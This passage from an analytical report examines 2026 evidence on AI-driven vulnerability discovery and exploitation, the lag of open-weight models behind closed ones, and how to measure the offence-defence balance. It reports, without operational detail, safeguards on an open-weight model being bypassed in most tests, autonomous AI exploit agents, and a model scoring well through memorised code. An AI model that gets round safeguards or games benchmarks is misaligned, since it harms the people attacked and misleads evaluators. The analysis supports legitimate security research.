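N-days account for more than half of the increase. In *Google*, a news report on the study, Greig (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting that attackers may find it easier to have AI tools analyse patches than to look for new zero-days. They offer this only as a possibility, because a count of attacks doesn't show which tools the attackers used.

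The eight-month average of 11 zero-days a month depends heavily on August, when the count jumped to 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The other seven months averaged about nine. Google's yearly totals were 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, or between 6.5 and 8.3 a month. A rise from that range to about nine could easily be chance.

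August's 22 zero-days are harder to dismiss. If zero-days turned up independently at a rate of nine a month, a month with 22 would occur less than once in a thousand months. But they aren't independent, because one group may use several in a single campaign. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's warning that campaigns and software makers' disclosure schedules can easily sway such small numbers. Several more months at the August level would be much better evidence of a lasting change.

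Attacks on flaws that Google rates high-risk quadrupled, the clearest increase in the figures. Greig explains that such a flaw must have a notable, direct effect on security, and that attackers can usually exploit it reliably and on a wide scale. The number of new high-risk flaws also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August, so attackers had more to choose from.

### Whether AI finds more dangerous flaws

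Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run code on a machine from elsewhere. Among other flaws, the share was 26%.

The difference could come entirely from where people point the tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of flaws in server software allow remote code execution, compared with 20% in other software. If AI agents make 75% of their finds in server software and people make 15% of theirs there, then 50% of the agents' finds will allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the people's. This gap would appear even though agents' and people's finds are equally likely to allow it within each category of software. Google's researchers also think that much of the difference reflects how research teams use their agents, often to audit infrastructure.

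ilsoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* reports that Google rated similar shares of AI-found and other flaws as high-risk (4% and 3%). AI-found flaws were more often rated medium-risk (58% against 28%) and less often low-risk.

Attackers don't clearly prefer flaws found by AI. VulnCheck linked 1,061 flaws to AI discovery and knew of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, according to The Next Web. That is about the same share as for all flaws in the first half of 2026. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%, so a moderate preference for or against these flaws could have gone unnoticed.

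VulnCheck's 1.3% is more than five times Google's 0.23%, mainly because VulnCheck logged 495 exploited flaws in six months, while Google logged 141 in eight. The two companies evidently see different attacks or require different evidence, so changes in one company's count over time are more informative than a comparison between the two.

Attackers quickly exploited at least one flaw found by AI. An autonomous agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let a stranger run commands. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week. The attackers may not have used AI themselves, but they benefited from a defender's discovery once it was public.

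### Attacks in which AI found the flaw or wrote the exploit

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had for the first time seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based tool for managing computers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code's textbook formatting and invented severity score suggested AI involvement.

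Such signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script but much weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person who already knew about the flaw could have asked a model for the code. The criminals planned to attack many targets, but their mistakes probably hindered them, so the exploit may have done little or no harm.

The evidence about exploit_agent is more direct, because Google found the software itself. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and leaving a way back in. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes the attack as the first observed in which an AI system discovered and exploited flaws without human intervention. "Discovered" overstates what the system did, since it started from published patches. The case is strong evidence that AI can automate n-day attacks, but it doesn't show that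 attackers' systems can find zero-days by themselves. Google knows less about the operator, and inferred their interest in French media, entertainment and education sites from activity on the server.

Other attackers have used AI agents for different parts of their attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at the company Dream found open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Google also saw one group use a modified version of PentAGI, a free framework for AI agents, to scan organisations across Asia between August and October.

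These cases are a minimum count. Google caught one operator who had left a server open and another whose script still contained a model's comments, but more careful attackers may never be detected.

### How long a head start can last

Restricting the best models gives defenders an advantage only until attackers can get similar ones elsewhere. Attackers' main route to similar models is open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 estimate from the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

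Let L be this lag, a the time a defender waits for access to a new closed model, and f the time it takes to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix. The defender finishes before attackers can download a similar model only if

a + f < L.

If L is 200 days, a defender who waits 30 days for access, finds a flaw in 20 and repairs it in 90 leaves 60 days for users to install the patch. Large organisations can take far longer than that to update nearly all their machines, so many would still be vulnerable when the open model arrived.

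Attackers may not have to wait that long. They can steal access to a closed model or get past its safeguards, and for some jobs an older model is good enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

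Each new closed model gives defenders a new head start, but only on flaws that attackers' current models can't find. Flaws that defenders have found but not patched become easier for attackers to find with every open release.

The lag also depends on the test. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared an earlier version, GLM 5.2, with closed models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four months on short tasks and almost seven on long attacks against simulated networks. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Epoch's later figure comes from a different index, so it doesn't show that the lag has since grown.

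GLM 5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview on browser-engine exploits, which suggests a shorter lag behind closed models than Epoch estimates. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts each, a difference that could easily be chance. GLM 5.3 came out in August, only about four months after Mythos Preview. Epoch's estimate would put it level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared.

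Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) take the more worrying view in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They write that Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start and that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Using simple techniques, they bypassed GLM 5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM's developer, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of earlier open models.

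Benchmarks may overstate what these models can do. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM 5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code memorised in training had contributed to the answer, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorised the original code can spot the planted change without working out why it is dangerous. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it isn't clear whether this makes the lag look shorter or longer.

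A lower price can partly make up for a model being less capable. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals on two simulated company networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak reached about 81% of the objectives, and a downloadable DeepSeek model reached 73%. But an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI's model.

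### Whether well-tested software is running out of flaws

Defenders could gain more than a few months if they used a head start to remove most of the flaws in important software. Repeated searches should then find fewer and fewer flaws.

curl first looked like a program with little left to find. *The First CVE Wave* (2026), a blog post, reports that Mythos Preview initially produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl and that only one held up. But the serious memory error of September and the OSS Scanner finds of November were still to come. The disappointing first result was evidently a poor guide to what remained.

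The supply of undiscovered flaws in the Linux kernel shows no sign of running out. In August, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described his team's search of the kernel at the Black Hat security conference. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, the team first found around 300 flaws with older GPT models, compared with the 479 that a newspaper had credited to Mythos. Better workflows raised the team's figure to about 600, and training on the properties of known vulnerabilities raised it to about 1,000. By then the team was finding flaws faster than it could write reports.

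The tools improved each time, so these rising numbers don't show that the supply of flaws is unlimited. The overlap between searches would be better evidence of how many there are. If half of the 479 Mythos flaws were also among the team's 1,000, and the searches were independent, the kernel would contain about 2,000 flaws that such tools can find. If only a tenth were, it would contain about 10,000. Defenders could hope to fix most of 2,000 flaws within a few years, but with 10,000 they would have barely started.

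Patch releases have grown too. Microsoft's monthly updates covered 169 flaws in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. Only 208 of the June flaws were Microsoft's own. Large releases remove many flaws from machines that install them promptly, but each one also gives attackers hundreds of patches to study.

At Black Hat, Shoshitaishvili's team argued that the usual disclosure process was already broken, because disclosing a flaw often increases the risk. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET was more hopeful after the same talk. He suggests that discovery may be approaching a peak, since the amount of old software is finite and developers can now scan new programs before release. He admits that his optimism may be misplaced. His prediction also depends on developers fixing the flaws they find, and on new code not adding flaws faster than they remove them.

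Google expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers build AI vulnerability-finding tools into their work, but warns that the transition will be dangerous (deSouza, 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*).

The overall counts show no peak yet. One forecast, reported in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, was far too low. By late September experts expected 96,000, which was also too low. The researchers who made the first forecast also found that the number of flaws needing urgent action had stayed flat. Google's figures for high-risk flaws suggest that this number was no longer flat by August.

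### What the counts cannot separate

A rise in known attacks can mean that there were more attacks or defenders noticed more of them. Suppose attackers used 35 flaws a month throughout 2025 and 2026. If defenders noticed 30% of them in the first year and 50% in the second, the known total would rise from 10.5 to 17.5 a month, almost exactly the increase Google reports. There is no evidence that detection improved this much, but Google's counts alone can't rule it out.

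Good defensive work can raise the number of recorded zero-days. When an AI scan finds a flaw that attackers have been using in secret, investigators can search old logs for signs of it and uncover past attacks. Attackers who expect a secret flaw to be discovered soon also have a reason to use it while they can. The August jump could therefore be partly a side effect of better searching.

Zero-days can also stay hidden, which makes the modest rise before August hard to interpret. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that either AI wasn't yet mature enough to find important zero-days at scale, or attackers were finding them and keeping them secret. He thought the second less likely. But Mythos Preview had already found important zero-days by April, so his first explanation fits only the models that attackers could use. GLM 5.3 was released in August, the month of the jump,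 but the timing alone is weak evidence of a link, and attackers may have started using some of August's zero-days earlier.

The number of published flaws depends on record-keeping as well as searching. GitHub and VulnCheck have added old flaws to the records, and the CVE Program has let more organisations issue CVE numbers. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, therefore shows published flaws and known attacks side by side but does not divide one by the other. Google's figure of one in 431 has the same problem. The Linux kernel alone received about 5,000 CVE numbers in the period Google studied, and Google saw attackers use none of them as zero-days. If the kernel's developers had numbered fewer minor bugs, the share of flaws under attack would have been higher even if attackers had done nothing differently.

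AI's share of the increase is also uncertain. CVE records rarely credit the tool that found the flaw. Cloud companies also often fix AI-found flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number, so Google expects public data to undercount them significantly. Epoch AI points out that severe flaws surged after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing in April, but other developers' models were improving at the same time.

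Comparing companies can rule out some of the other causes. Mediafax reproduces a social media post about a paper on 13 large American firms in Project Glasswing. After these firms received Mythos Preview, the number of flaws they disclosed rose by about 120% relative to 267 Chinese technology firms, which couldn't use it, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. The gain was only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, perhaps because those firms were using other AI models. Bug hunters also moved from the 13 firms' software to other companies', which would add flaws to the comparison group and make the gain look smaller. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so they may have differed from the others in ways the comparison doesn't account for. The paper counts disclosed flaws, and disclosing more of them may not lead to fewer break-ins.

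### What a decisive measurement would need

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, judged it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI. It came out in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. The newer data leave much less doubt that AI can find serious flaws and help turn patches into attacks. But they don't show which side benefits more, because none of the counts compares the harm attackers did with the harm defenders prevented.

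A better study would follow a fixed group of organisations and count break-ins and losses. Investigators would examine every organisation's logs to the same standard each year, so that better detection would not look like more attacks. A developer with more applicants than places for a restricted model could draw lots to decide who gets it first. Because the two groups would differ only by chance, a later difference in break-ins would show the effect of access.

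If 5% of organisations normally suffered a serious break-in each year and access cut this to 4%, such a trial would need about 6,700 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thirteen firms are far too few, however carefully researchers choose the comparison group.

Researchers can't randomly assign AI models to criminals, so they need another way to test whether AI speeds up attacks. They could run identical decoy servers with a fixed set of flaws and record how soon after each patch the first working attack arrives. If that interval repeatedly shortened after the release of a strong open-weight model, and only then, AI would be the likely cause. Existing decoys already record some of this data. In the first week of September 2026, Zero Day Clock's chart of attacks on decoys included attempts to use a flaw published in 2017, so the test would also have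 to separate new AI-made attacks from old scripts that are still running.

To test whether flaws are running out, researchers could run one unchanged scanner on the same programs every few months, after maintainers had fixed the flaws it found before, and record when each new find entered the code. If the scanner found fewer old flaws each time, the supply it can detect would be shrinking. Running a newer scanner alongside it would show how many flaws the first one could not detect.

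Researchers would also need to know what each side spends, because the offence-defence balance is a ratio of costs. Companies rarely publish what they spend on finding and fixing vulnerabilities and installing patches, and attackers don't publish their spending at all. Vals's prices cover only the cost of using the model in an attack on a simulated network, not the cost of choosing victims, keeping access or making money from stolen data.
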